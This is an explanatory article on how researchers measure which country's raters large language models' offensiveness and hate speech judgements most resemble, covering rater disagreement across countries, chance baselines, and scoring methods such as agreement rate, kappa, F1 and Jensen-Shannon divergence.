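# Which country's raters do language models' offensiveness judgements most resemble?

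## What does it mean for a model to judge offensiveness like the raters of one country?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce and classify language from very large amounts of text. When asked whether a post is offensive, it usually gives a verdict. But people in different countries often disagree about the same post, so a single verdict agrees with some of them and contradicts others. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to measure whose judgements the models come closest to by giving the same posts to a model and to people in several countries and comparing the answers.

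Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, asked people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China to judge 300 memes. One is captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". Most of the German raters called it hate speech, but most raters in each of the other four countries did not. Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the night set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. A German reader probably sees at once whom the joke is about, while a reader in Mexico may not see that it targets anyone.

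A model that answers "hate speech" here agrees only with the German majority, while one that answers "not hate speech" agrees with the other four majorities. "It depends on the country" might be the most informative reply, but Bui and colleagues made their models choose one of two options (the human judges could also answer "I don't know"). A platform has a similar problem because it must either leave the meme up or take it down.

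### Terms

A rater is someone researchers pay or recruit to judge whether an item (one post, comment or meme) is offensive or hateful. Many papers use the term "annotator" instead.

A hate speech label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether an item attacks a group, while an offensiveness rating grades how offensive the item is. Bui and colleagues collected labels, as did Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings in *D3CODE*, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) describes offensive language as the wider category and hate speech as the part of it that targets protected groups or minorities. A stream of profanity at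 one motorist can therefore get the top offensiveness rating without being hate speech. So a model that agrees with a country's raters on labels may not agree with them on ratings.

Several raters in each country judge every item, so researchers have to summarise their answers. One summary is the majority label, which is the answer that more than half of a country's raters gave. Another is the rating distribution, which is the share of raters who chose each answer. Suppose five raters in country A and five in country B judge the same post, and three in A but all five in B call it hateful. The majority label is "hate" in both countries, but the distributions are 60/40 in A and 100/0 in B. If one rater switched from "hate" to "not hate", the majority label would change in A but not in B, and the majority labels alone don't show this difference.

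The default judgement is the one a model gives when the prompt names no country, persona or audience. Alipour and colleagues focus on it because people who use models to classify content rarely have demographic information to put in the prompt. Ordinary use will therefore reproduce any lean in the default judgement.

### The measurement, in order

Researchers first select posts that may divide raters, because posts that everyone judges alike reveal no differences between countries. Davani and colleagues drew half of their comments from around the middle of an existing toxicity scale, where earlier raters had disagreed most, and another 40% from comments that mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an older collection with a mostly North American slant. They then added 600 from Reddit and YouTube by searching for words that people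 in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa had named as hateful in their own countries. This selection makes differences between countries easier to detect, but the scores are a poor guide to everyday traffic on a platform, where most posts are presumably harmless and models and people would agree far more often.

Raters in every country then judge the same items, because otherwise a difference between two countries' ratings could come from differences between the posts.

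| Study | Items | Raters | Groups compared | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1,580 English posts | 1,061 | Australia, United Kingdom, Singapore, United States, South Africa | Hate or non-hate |
| Bui and colleagues | 300 memes, each in five languages | 445 | United States, Germany, Mexico, India, China | Hate or non-hate |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,554 English comments | 4,309 | 21 countries in eight regions | Five-point scale |

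Researchers decide who counts as a rater "from" a country, and their decision affects the result. Lee and colleagues wanted people who held the nationality, lived in the country and had spent most of their lives there. Bui and colleagues also required native speakers who described themselves as belonging to only one culture, though they dropped the residence rule for India and China when they ran out of candidates. *Jury Duty* (2026), which covers contestable questions about images rather than hate speech, instead used five American and five mainland Chinese raters who were all fluent in both cultures. *Jury Duty* acknowledges that this probably narrows the gap between the two groups.

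The number of raters behind each judgement also matters. Lee and colleagues obtained five labels per post from every country. Davani and colleagues guaranteed three ratings per comment from every region, but a region holds two to four countries, so a given country may have supplied one rating or none for any one comment. Their data are therefore much better suited to comparing regions item by item than to comparing countries. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) relied on volunteers who came to a website to learn how their answers compared with other people's. It grouped countries into clusters with very uneven numbers of hate speech judgements, from 4,025 by people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries to 54 by people from the Baltic countries.

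Researchers then reduce the ratings to something a model's answer can match. Both Lee and colleagues and Bui and colleagues used the majority label. When a country's raters tied, Bui and colleagues collected more answers until one label had a majority. Santy and colleagues averaged the answers within each group and acknowledged that this can hide individual variation. A rating distribution keeps that variation but needs more raters per item to estimate reliably.

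The model then judges the same items. Its answer can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options, so one prompt is not enough. Lee and colleagues wrote five versions of the question, ran each with the options in both orders, and averaged the results over the ten prompts. Bui and colleagues used six prompts. The models in both studies are now old. The newest that Lee and colleagues tested was a GPT-4 version from November 2023, and Bui and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o.

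A simple score is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the model's label matches a country's majority label. GPT-4o, for instance, matched the American label on 75.8% of the English-language memes and the Indian label on 63.1%. For graded ratings, researchers use correlations or measures of the distance between distributions. They repeat the calculation for every country and then rank the countries.

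Some country will always come first in such a list, even if the differences between countries are due to chance. Lee and colleagues tested whether each model's highest score differed significantly from its lowest. A significant difference shows that the model does not match all countries equally well, but not that the first country is really ahead of the second. Bui and colleagues also tested the difference between first and second.

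Saying that a model judges like the raters of one country means only that, on the items and measure used in a particular test, its default judgements agreed more closely with that country's raters than with raters from the other countries tested.

### From a lean to a rule

The claim matters in practice because models are taking over work once done by groups of people. Alipour and colleagues note a growing literature on language models as a quick and inexpensive substitute for human raters, and that paid raters already use models for their tasks. In their own tests on five datasets of offensive language, models from 2024 predicted the pooled human verdict about as well as individual human raters did, and better in three of the five. This gives anyone with many posts to label a good reason to replace raters with a model, but a single model brings the same tendencies to every post, while a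 pool of raters contains disagreement and its organisers can change who is in it.

Social media companies are making the same substitution on a much larger scale. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, would cut back on outside moderators as it tested tools built on language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times, models have replaced people for roughly half of Meta's moderation requests, and the company wants that share to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human moderators when enforcing its policies. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays complaints from staff that the systems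 miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. In its reply, Meta mainly denied political bias, but it also said that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules".

Raters can still disagree when they share a rule, though. Bui and colleagues gave every rater a definition of hate speech beforehand, with examples in the rater's own language, and the German raters still judged the Cologne meme differently from the rest. A person or system has to decide whether a particular joke falls under the rule. If one model decides for every country, its lean becomes the rule in practice instead of one opinion among many. It is uncertain how far this applies to Meta, because the country comparisons did not cover its systems. Those systems learn from human reviewers' past decisions and enforce a written policy, so their lean could differ from that of a general-purpose model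 that is simply asked for a judgement.

### Resemblance is not correctness

Each country's majority label serves in turn as the answer key in these tests, so the agreement rate, which papers often call "accuracy", depends on which country's key is used. The verdict "not hate speech" on the Cologne meme is accurate by the Mexican key but inaccurate by the German one, even though the model is the same. Davani and colleagues say that they do not treat any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's and do not intend their results to define platform policies.

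Santy and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, warning that researchers who leave a Western lean alone risk imposing Western standards on everyone else. That may well be right, but it depends on the premise that a tool used in many countries should not follow the standards of a few, which counting matches between models and raters cannot establish. The premise is plausible for a global platform but has little force for a forum that serves only German readers, whose owner presumably wants a German lean. Santy and colleagues themselves defend tools built for particular communities and deny that every language technology has to work for everyone.

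Finding that a model's judgements resemble those of one country's raters also does not tell us why they do. Alipour and colleagues found that the difficulty of the posts and the sensitivity of individual raters explained more of the match between models and raters than demographic traits did. Their study compared raters by gender and ethnicity, not by country. They caution against treating raters as representative of their group and against describing models as if they were people with a point of view.

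### Country as a stand-in for culture

Most of this research is meant to study culture, but uses nationality because it is easy to record. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of 90 studies, counted 37 that used geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. More recent papers are more cautious about these proxies. *CultureMINE* (2026), another survey, accepts that they are practical but warns that they can make culture look fixed and uniform and hide the diversity within a group. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) adds that a benchmark can look cross-cultural and still test only a small part of culture.

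Lee and colleagues equate culture with nationality, which they call a starting point, and mention Singapore, whose population includes Chinese, Malay and Indian communities. Five raters per post can hardly represent all of them. India has thousands of ethnic and tribal groups, but in the study by Bui and colleagues, "India" means native Hindi speakers on one recruitment website, some of whom may live abroad. A model's score for "India" therefore measures how closely it matches those raters. The result may hold for other Indians, but the study provides no way to check.

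Which country comes out closest also depends on which countries a study includes. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Bui and colleagues had raters from Canada or Nigeria, so neither could have detected it if a model's judgements were closest to those of raters there. The United States is the only country the two studies share. Lee and colleagues can compare it with the United Kingdom and Australia, the other two countries in what they call the core Anglosphere. In Bui and colleagues' study, only the American raters worked in English, so a high American score could reflect a lean towards the United States or towards English-speaking countries in general.

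## How far do raters in different countries disagree about the same content?

A model can match one country's raters better than another's only if the two groups disagree, and they often do. Studies by Lee and colleagues and by Bui and colleagues each compared raters from five countries, and in both, all five majority labels matched on only about half of the items. But with only five raters per group, two groups from the same country can also reach different majorities. Both studies therefore tried to work out how much of the disagreement is related to country and how much is chance.

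### How the researchers chose their material

The 980 older posts in CREHate, Lee and colleagues' dataset, come from a collection of Reddit, Twitter and hate-site posts already labelled years before by raters in the United States and Canada. The team selected posts about a range of targets, such as race, religion, gender and disability, and included two with a hateful label for every one without.

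The 600 newer posts came from country-specific Reddit forums and comments under news channels' YouTube videos, with 150 posts each for Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa. For each country, two raters from that country judged 300 candidates. The researchers kept 50 posts that neither rater called hateful, 50 that both did and 50 that only one did, so raters from the same country had already disagreed about a third of the newer posts.

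The instructions told raters to judge each post from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see it. A Singaporean who found a post hateful could therefore mark it as harmless because she expected other Singaporeans not to mind it. This may have increased the differences between countries, though Lee and colleagues report no comparison with raters who gave only their own view.

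Bui and colleagues built their dataset, Multi3Hate, from a website where users add captions to stock images. They picked 45 images on 15 topics, including Islam, Mexico, feminism and the police. They wanted memes whose meaning depends on the picture, so they used Meta's language model Llama 3 to find captions that it classed as hateful alongside a description of the image but not on their own. This means a language model helped choose the items on which other models were later tested. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and the researchers dropped captions that relied on wordplay.

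In Multi3Hate, at least five raters per country saw each meme in their own language. The memes came from a mainly English-language website, so Indian and Chinese raters usually saw translated memes from the English-speaking internet. The dataset therefore cannot show how far countries disagree about memes that people in India or China make for each other.

D3CODE, a dataset by Davani and colleagues, takes its comments from two older collections by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each rater judged 40 comments. Half of the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive" language, and the rest used their own. All raters worked in English and reported high fluency, so those from countries such as Egypt or Vietnam are probably unrepresentative of their populations. The regions have similar numbers of raters, with over 500 each, but the numbers per country vary widely, with 444 in India, 57 in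 Qatar and 43 in South Korea.

### How often the majority labels differ

| | CREHate (posts) | Multi3Hate (memes) |
|---|---|---|
| All five countries have the same majority label | 56.2% | 44% |
| Four countries against one | 25.5% | 30% |
| Three countries against two | 18.3% | 26% |
| Average agreement between two countries | 78.8% | 74% |
| Pair that agrees most | Australia and United Kingdom, 83.7% | United States and Germany, 78% |
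| Pair that agrees least | Singapore and South Africa, 74.0% | United States and India, 67% |

A post on which every country splits three to two in favour of "hate" still counts in the first row.

Agreement of 67% is lower than it may sound, because unrelated labels would match on about half of the memes, given that American and Indian raters each called between half and two-thirds of them hateful. These rates are for deliberately divisive material, though. The studies also differ in their countries, their languages and how they selected items, so the lower figures for memes don't show that memes are more divisive than text.

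Countries disagreed more about some subjects than others. In Multi3Hate, the average pair of countries agreed on about 78% of the memes about religion and 77% of those about ethnicity, but 69% of those about nationality and 61% of those in the LGBTQ+ category. American and Chinese raters agreed on 42% of the LGBTQ+ memes, or eight out of 19. All 19 are about transgender people, and the sample is so small that a different choice of a few memes could have changed the result a lot.

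In CREHate, average agreement was 80.5% on the older, mostly North American posts and 76.2% on the newer ones, with a low of 72.9% on the posts collected for Australia. Lee and colleagues plausibly link the gap to the newer posts' local subjects. But they also chose the newer posts by a different method, which guaranteed a share of borderline cases and may also have lowered agreement.

### Separating country from chance

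Lee and colleagues compared the real countries with random groups to see how much of this disagreement would have occurred anyway. Each post has 25 answers, five from each country. For every post, they randomly drew two groups of five answers, ignoring country, and took each group's majority label. They then counted how often the two labels matched across the dataset, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times.

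Suppose 20 of a post's 25 raters call it hateful and five do not. If those five are all Singaporean, Singapore's majority label differs from the other four countries', but if each country has one of them, all five majority labels match. Shuffling the 25 answers into random groups of five gives the same result in both cases, with two groups' majority labels agreeing more than nine times in ten. So if two countries agree much less often than random groups do, their raters' answers must cluster by country.

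The random groups in CREHate agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. If country made no difference, nearly all the real country pairs should fall within two or three standard deviations of 81%. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 8.4 points below that figure, and agreement between Singapore and the United Kingdom was 5.0 points below. The average over all ten pairs was about 2.6 points below, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for the differences.

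Two of the pairs agreed more than the random groups did. The United States and the United Kingdom did so by 1.8 standard deviations, and Australia and the United Kingdom by 3.2. Each random group mixes raters from all five countries, so raters from two countries with similar views can easily agree more often than two random groups do.

Bui and colleagues repeated the test on their memes, with similar results. Their random groups agreed on 79% of memes, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. That is larger than for the 1,580 posts, mainly because a sample of 300 memes leaves more room for chance. Agreement between the United States and India was 6.0 standard deviations below the random average, and agreement between Germany and India was 5.5 below. But in three of the ten pairs, those of Germany with Mexico, the United States and China, agreement was not significantly below that average.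 German and Chinese raters disagreed on these memes about as often as two mixed groups would have. In both studies, people in some pairs of countries clearly see hate speech differently, but neither study shows that this holds for countries in general. The largest gaps in each study involve one country, Singapore in CREHate and India in Multi3Hate.

Two countries in CREHate disagree on about 21% of posts on average, while two random groups of raters disagree on 19%. For the memes, the figures are 26% and 21%. Most of the disagreement between two countries' majority labels would therefore have appeared between any two panels this small. The comparison probably understates the effect of country somewhat, because the random groups contain raters from every country, so some of the disagreement between them is also national. Two separate groups of five raters from the same country would be a better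 baseline, but neither study could form them because each had only about five raters per country for each item.

Even a clear difference between countries may come from how the raters were recruited rather than from their nationality. Lee and colleagues recruited their Singaporean raters through one company, their American raters through another and everyone else through a third, and they acknowledge that each platform attracts different people. This could partly explain why the Singaporean raters differed from the rest. Bui and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting everyone on the same website.

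### Ratings in 21 countries

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper to D3CODE, compared the average ratings given by raters in the eight regions. On a five-point scale that appears to start at 0, raters in the Arab countries gave the highest average, 1.19, followed by those in Latin America, with 1.13. Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) tied for the lowest, at 0.80. The averages differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

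With more than 100,000 ratings, however, even small differences become statistically significant. The largest gap between regions is 0.39 of a point, about a tenth of the scale, while the standard deviation of the ratings within each of these four regions is 1.2 to 1.5 points. Individual countries differ more, with average ratings above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina and below 0.6 in China. Davani and colleagues suspect that China's low average partly reflects an unusual group of raters, two-thirds of whom were aged 30 to 50, and found that the regional differences remain when those raters are excluded.

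Davani and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in ratings comes from individuals, countries and regions. Differences between individual raters explained 39.5% of it, the rater's country 2.9% and the region 0.7%. Where someone lives is therefore a weak predictor of how harshly they will rate a comment, and Davani and colleagues find that individual moral values matter more. This is consistent with the random-group results, because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual variation and so makes a weak tendency shared by many people in a country easier to detect than it is in single answers.

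The two results also measure different things. As the paper describes its model, the 2.9% reflects how high or low a country's raters score comments in general. Two countries can have the same average and still object to different comments. For example, average ratings in North America and Western Europe did not differ significantly. Yet in a list of the comments that divided the regions most, North American raters found an attack on transgender athletes offensive and Western European raters did not. They split the same way on a comment asking whether public support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Only Latin America and the Arab countries agreed with North America on both comments. Each region's verdict on a comment comes from only about three raters, though, so any one of these splits could be due to chance.

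Some regions may also not have a shared view of their own. Davani and colleagues divided the agreement among raters within a region by their agreement with raters elsewhere, so a ratio above 1 means raters agree more with their own region. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest ratio, 1.36. The ratio was 1.31 for North America, 1.04 for India and Singapore together, and exactly 1.00 for the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). In this sample, raters in the Sinosphere agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the rest of the world, so a model whose judgements of these comments resembled theirs would not be following a shared regional standard.

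The regional differences were somewhat smaller among raters who received a shared definition than among those who did not, but they were still significant.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements seem to come from what raters know. CREHate includes a joke about trees in Harlem that likens Black people to apes. Most raters in four countries called it hate speech, but most in South Africa did not, even though 77% of the South African raters were Black. The most likely explanation is that many of them did not know that Harlem is a Black neighbourhood of New York. Another post uses a British slur for Travellers, and Australia was the only country where most raters judged it not hateful. Raters also tended to choose "I don't know" less often for posts from their own country.

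Raters who know the context are sometimes more lenient. Most raters in both Australia and Britain labelled a complaint about self-righteous Malays as hate speech, but most raters in Singapore, where Malays are a large minority, did not.

Two members of Lee and colleagues' team read 400 of the 692 posts on which countries had disagreed and assigned each a probable reason from an existing list. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by the raters' personal bias on divisive topics, then swearing and missing information. Personal bias and missing information came up more often in the newer, local posts, while wordplay and swearing were more common in the older ones.

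These figures are weaker evidence about the causes of disagreement than they look. The researchers did not ask raters to explain their answers, but inferred "personal bias" whenever a post dealt with a contentious subject such as politics or Covid-19. They also classified only posts on which countries disagreed. Sarcasm may be just as common in the posts on which all five countries agreed, and if so, it would not explain the disagreement.

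Bui and colleagues asked seven people, none of them the original raters, to explain in their own words why the majority of Indian raters and the majority of American raters disagreed about certain memes. All seven spoke Hindi and English, and each had been born in one of the two countries and lived in the other. Sensitivity about minorities and differing social norms together made up 53.6% of the reasons they gave. One participant said that a joke about brown people mocks a minority in the United States but not in India, where brown people are the majority. Another thought that Indian raters would take offence at a meme on behalf of the father in it, because they expect a father to discipline his children.

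Political history and stereotypes that exist in only one of the two countries accounted for another 31%. A crude attack on Chinese communism, for instance, may seem more acceptable to Americans because of the Cold War. Translation errors made up 5.2% and unclear cases 10.3%. The participants had firsthand knowledge of both countries, while Lee and colleagues' two readers lacked it for most of the countries they considered. Still, people asked to explain a difference between two cultures tend to find a cultural explanation, even where the majority label depended on a single vote.

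D3CODE offers a different kind of evidence that gives some support to the importance of minorities. Verdicts varied most between regions on comments that mention a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation, and less on comments chosen only because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

### Does disagreement grow with cultural distance?

If culture explains the disagreement, raters from countries with more different cultures should disagree more. Lee and colleagues tested this with an index of cultural distance, which combines the differences between two countries' scores in Geert Hofstede's international surveys of work-related values. Across the ten pairs of countries, raters tended to agree less when the cultural distance was greater (r = -0.658, p = 0.039).

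Ten pairs is a very small sample, and the pairs are not independent because each of the five countries appears in four of them. The p-value does not account for this dependence. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances from 2.2 to 3.8, while the other six are all below 0.5. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between Singapore and the other four countries, and anything else that sets Singapore's raters apart, including the platform that recruited them, would produce a similar correlation.

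South Africa is culturally the closest of the four countries to Singapore on this index, yet its raters agree least with Singapore's. Australia and the United States are almost identical on the index (0.015 apart), but Australian raters agree most with those in the United Kingdom.

Even in D3CODE, which covers raters in 21 countries, a single country can determine whether a result is significant. Davani and colleagues tested whether raters in countries culturally closer to the United States give lower offensiveness ratings. They found a tendency in that direction, but it was significant only when they excluded China (p = 0.005, compared with p = 0.18 when China was included).

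## How is a model's resemblance to a country's raters scored?

When a country's raters disagree about a set of posts, a model can resemble them by giving the answers most of them gave, coming close to the split between them, or ranking the posts by offensiveness in the same order. Different scores measure these resemblances, so the closest country can vary with the score. The result also depends on how researchers get the model's judgement, because some methods yield only a label and others yield a distribution.

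### Getting a verdict from a model

The simplest method is a forced choice. Lee and colleagues made their models answer with a single letter, a or b, for hate or non-hate. They also set the GPT models' temperature, which controls how random their word choice is, to 0, so that the models always picked the most likely word. This method gives each post one label, which doesn't show whether the post was borderline or obvious.

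Swapping the order of the options cancels out a model's preference for one position in the list. If a model picks the first option both times, it answers "hate" once and "non-hate" once, so it matches every country exactly once. The post then adds the same amount to every country's average.

Swapping the options doesn't address the wording of the question, which can matter a lot. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, asked 11 models how many people would agree with various moral rules of thumb, with five possible answers from "almost nobody" to "almost everybody". When the prompt listed the options without explanation, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were on average 1.7 to 1.9 steps away from the raters' most common answer. Adding a table that described the options cut this to between 0.5 and 0.7. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the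 same table increased the distance from about 0.8 to about 1.3. Averaging over several prompts prevents one wording from deciding the result, but the average covers only the wordings the researchers thought of.

A forced choice may also make a model look more decided than it otherwise would. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and disputed social norms. In an early test, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt offered no neutral answer, and was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt offered one. Even with a neutral option, the models in the study took sides much more often when they judged two opposing arguments than when they answered the question directly.

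Researchers can instead ask for a numerical offensiveness rating. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) used two wordings of a request to rate a text from 1 to 5. This gives a graded answer, but still only one per text.

One way to get a distribution is to read it from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer must be a (offensive) or b (not offensive), researchers can take the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

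$$p(\text{offensive}) = \frac{P(a)}{P(a)+P(b)}$$

If token a has a probability of 0.56 and token b has 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, the result is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. This takes a single query, but companies don't always release these probabilities. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, could get them for only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's service, and not at all for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

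Repeated sampling works with any model. Researchers ask the same question many times at a temperature above 0 and count the answers, so 70 replies of "offensive" out of 100 also give 0.70. This takes more computation, and the result depends on the temperature.

The same model can look closer to or further from the same people depending on which of the two methods is used. Lee, An and Thorne compared models' and people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. When one version of GPT-3 had to write out its answer, it was slightly closer to the human answers with token probabilities (a distance of 0.28) than with sampling (0.32). The gap was larger for Stable Vicuna, at 0.33 with token probabilities and 0.50 with sampling. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the task did not involve offensiveness.

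Researchers can also ask the model to state a distribution over answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had models up to GPT-5 give a percentage for each possible answer to a survey question, after showing them five examples of the format. They avoided token probabilities because these are often poorly calibrated (a probability of 0.70 doesn't necessarily mean the model is right 70% of the time) and because an earlier comparison had found stated distributions more accurate. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) instead asked the model for a label and its percentage confidence in that label, separately for offensive language and hate speech.

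A model's confidence in its own answer differs from its estimate of public opinion. A model could be 95% confident that a post meets a definition of offensive language and still predict that a third of raters would disagree. Token probabilities and repeated sampling measure the model's confidence in its own answer. Comparing them with the split among raters assumes that a model should be unsure wherever people are divided, which is a reasonable aim but not something most models are asked to do.

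Collecting more answers from a model reduces random error, but it can't correct a bias. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether confidence intervals based on model labels contained the figure that human labels gave. The models included newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. For offensiveness, the intervals were narrow but centred on the wrong value. Those from a typical combination of model and prompt contained the human figure only 9% of the time, and those from the best combinations 73%.

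### Four posts and three countries

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities that four posts are offensive, and 20 raters in each of three countries answer yes or no to whether each post is offensive. Each country's row shows the share of its raters who answered yes.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Country A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
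| Country B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Country C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

### Matching labels

The agreement rate needs only labels:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{number of items with the same label}}{\text{number of items}}$$

The model labels posts 1 and 2 "offensive", since its probability for each is above 0.5, and posts 3 and 4 "not offensive". Country A's majority labels are the same, so the agreement rate is 100%. Country B's majority labels differ from the model's on posts 2 and 3, and country C's majority finds none of the posts offensive, so the model agrees with each of these two countries on two of the four posts, or 50%.

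The agreement rate is based on majority labels, so it doesn't reflect how close each vote was. If two raters in country B had answered differently on each of posts 2 and 3, B's agreement rate would also have been 100%.

The agreement rate also ignores the model's confidence. *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with raters grouped by gender and ethnicity, partly on CREHate. It used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability a model gives a label and the rater's choice, counted as 1 if the rater chose that label and 0 if not. Some models predicted minority groups' labels accurately but with low confidence, which the agreement rate alone would not have shown.

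How often a country's raters label items hateful can also raise a model's agreement rate with them. In the study by Bui and colleagues, the majority label was "hateful" for 63% of the memes among Chinese raters and 51% among American raters. A program that called every meme hateful would therefore match China on 63% of the memes and the United States on 51%, without using any information about either country.

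Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the two base rates would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. The program that calls everything hateful gets a kappa of 0 for both countries. In the four-post example, the model calls half the posts offensive, so the expected agreement is 50% with any country, and kappa is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Like the agreement rate, kappa doesn't reflect how divided the raters were. When almost every item has the same label, expected agreement is so high that a few mismatches can change kappa a lot.

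The F1 score concentrates on one of the two labels, usually "hateful" or "offensive":

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the posts that both the model and the country's majority call offensive, $FP$ those that only the model does, and $FN$ those that only the country's majority does. The score for A is 1. For B it is 0.5, because both sides call post 1 offensive but each also calls one post offensive that the other does not. For C it is 0, because C's majority disagrees with both of the model's "offensive" labels. F1 separates B from C, which the agreement rate did not, but it ignores posts that both sides call harmless. If F1 were computed for the label "not offensive" instead, C would score 0.67 and B would still score 0.5.

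Lee and colleagues used F1 to compare countries with each other. Average F1 for the non-hate label was about 0.81 for both the older, mostly North American posts and the newer, local ones, but for the hate label it fell from 0.80 to 0.68. Part of that fall is due to the hate label being rarer among the newer posts, not to countries having particular trouble agreeing on which local posts are hateful. For a given amount of disagreement, F1 for a label drops as the label becomes rarer, and the scores imply that countries labelled roughly half of the older posts hateful but only about 37% of the newer ones. If they had labelled half of the newer posts hateful, with the same amount of disagreement, F1 on those posts would have been about 0.76 for both labels.

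### Measuring the distance between distributions

The most direct comparison of distributions is the mean absolute difference:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

where $m_i$ is the model's probability for post $i$ and $h_i$ the share of raters who called it offensive. B is now the closest country. The model is off by 0.10 on every post for B and by 0.25 on every post for C, while for A the average is 0.375. Squaring the differences before averaging them gives the mean squared error, which penalises a few large misses more than many small ones. Neither score is affected by which side of 0.5 a number falls on, so B does well although its majority disagrees with the model on half of the posts.

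Galarnyk and colleagues numbered the five options from 0 to 4 and took the difference between the model's answer and the raters' most common one, because an agreement rate would treat a miss by one step the same as a miss by four. Their score still leaves out the variation among raters, as they acknowledge.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible answers $k$, it is

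$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It measures, in bits, how badly $Q$ predicts answers that follow $P$. It is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the value. The average for C is 0.27 with the model as $P$ and 0.22 with the raters as $P$.

The divergence is infinite when the model gives a probability above 0 to an answer that no rater chose. All 20 raters in country A called post 1 offensive, but the model gives "not offensive" a probability of 0.30. The calculation therefore divides 0.30 by 0, and this one post makes A's average infinite. Putting the raters first in the formula gives A an average of 0.69, but the divergence is still infinite whenever the model gives a probability of 0 to an answer that some rater chose, as happens with repeated sampling if the model gives the same reply every time. Researchers can replace each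 zero with a small number, but the score then depends on the number they choose. For post 1, replacing the raters' zero with 0.01 gives a divergence of 1.1 bits, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 2.1 bits.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

$M$ is 0 only for answers that neither side gives, so the divergence is always finite. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For post 1 in country A, the average distribution is 0.85 to 0.15 and the divergence is 0.17. Over the four posts, the average divergence is 0.22 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.06 for C, so B is again the closest. Some papers, including the one by Lee, An and Thorne, use the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. The three averages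 would then be 0.47, 0.09 and 0.24, so numbers from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

Both divergences ignore the order of the answers on a graded scale. Suppose that every rater chooses 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that puts all of its probability on 2 and a model that puts it all on 5 both get the worst possible Jensen-Shannon divergence, 1 bit. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how many steps the answers would have to move for the distributions to match, which is one step for the first model and four for the second. Liu and colleagues divide this distance by the largest possible one and subtract the result from 1, so the two models would score 0.75 and 0.

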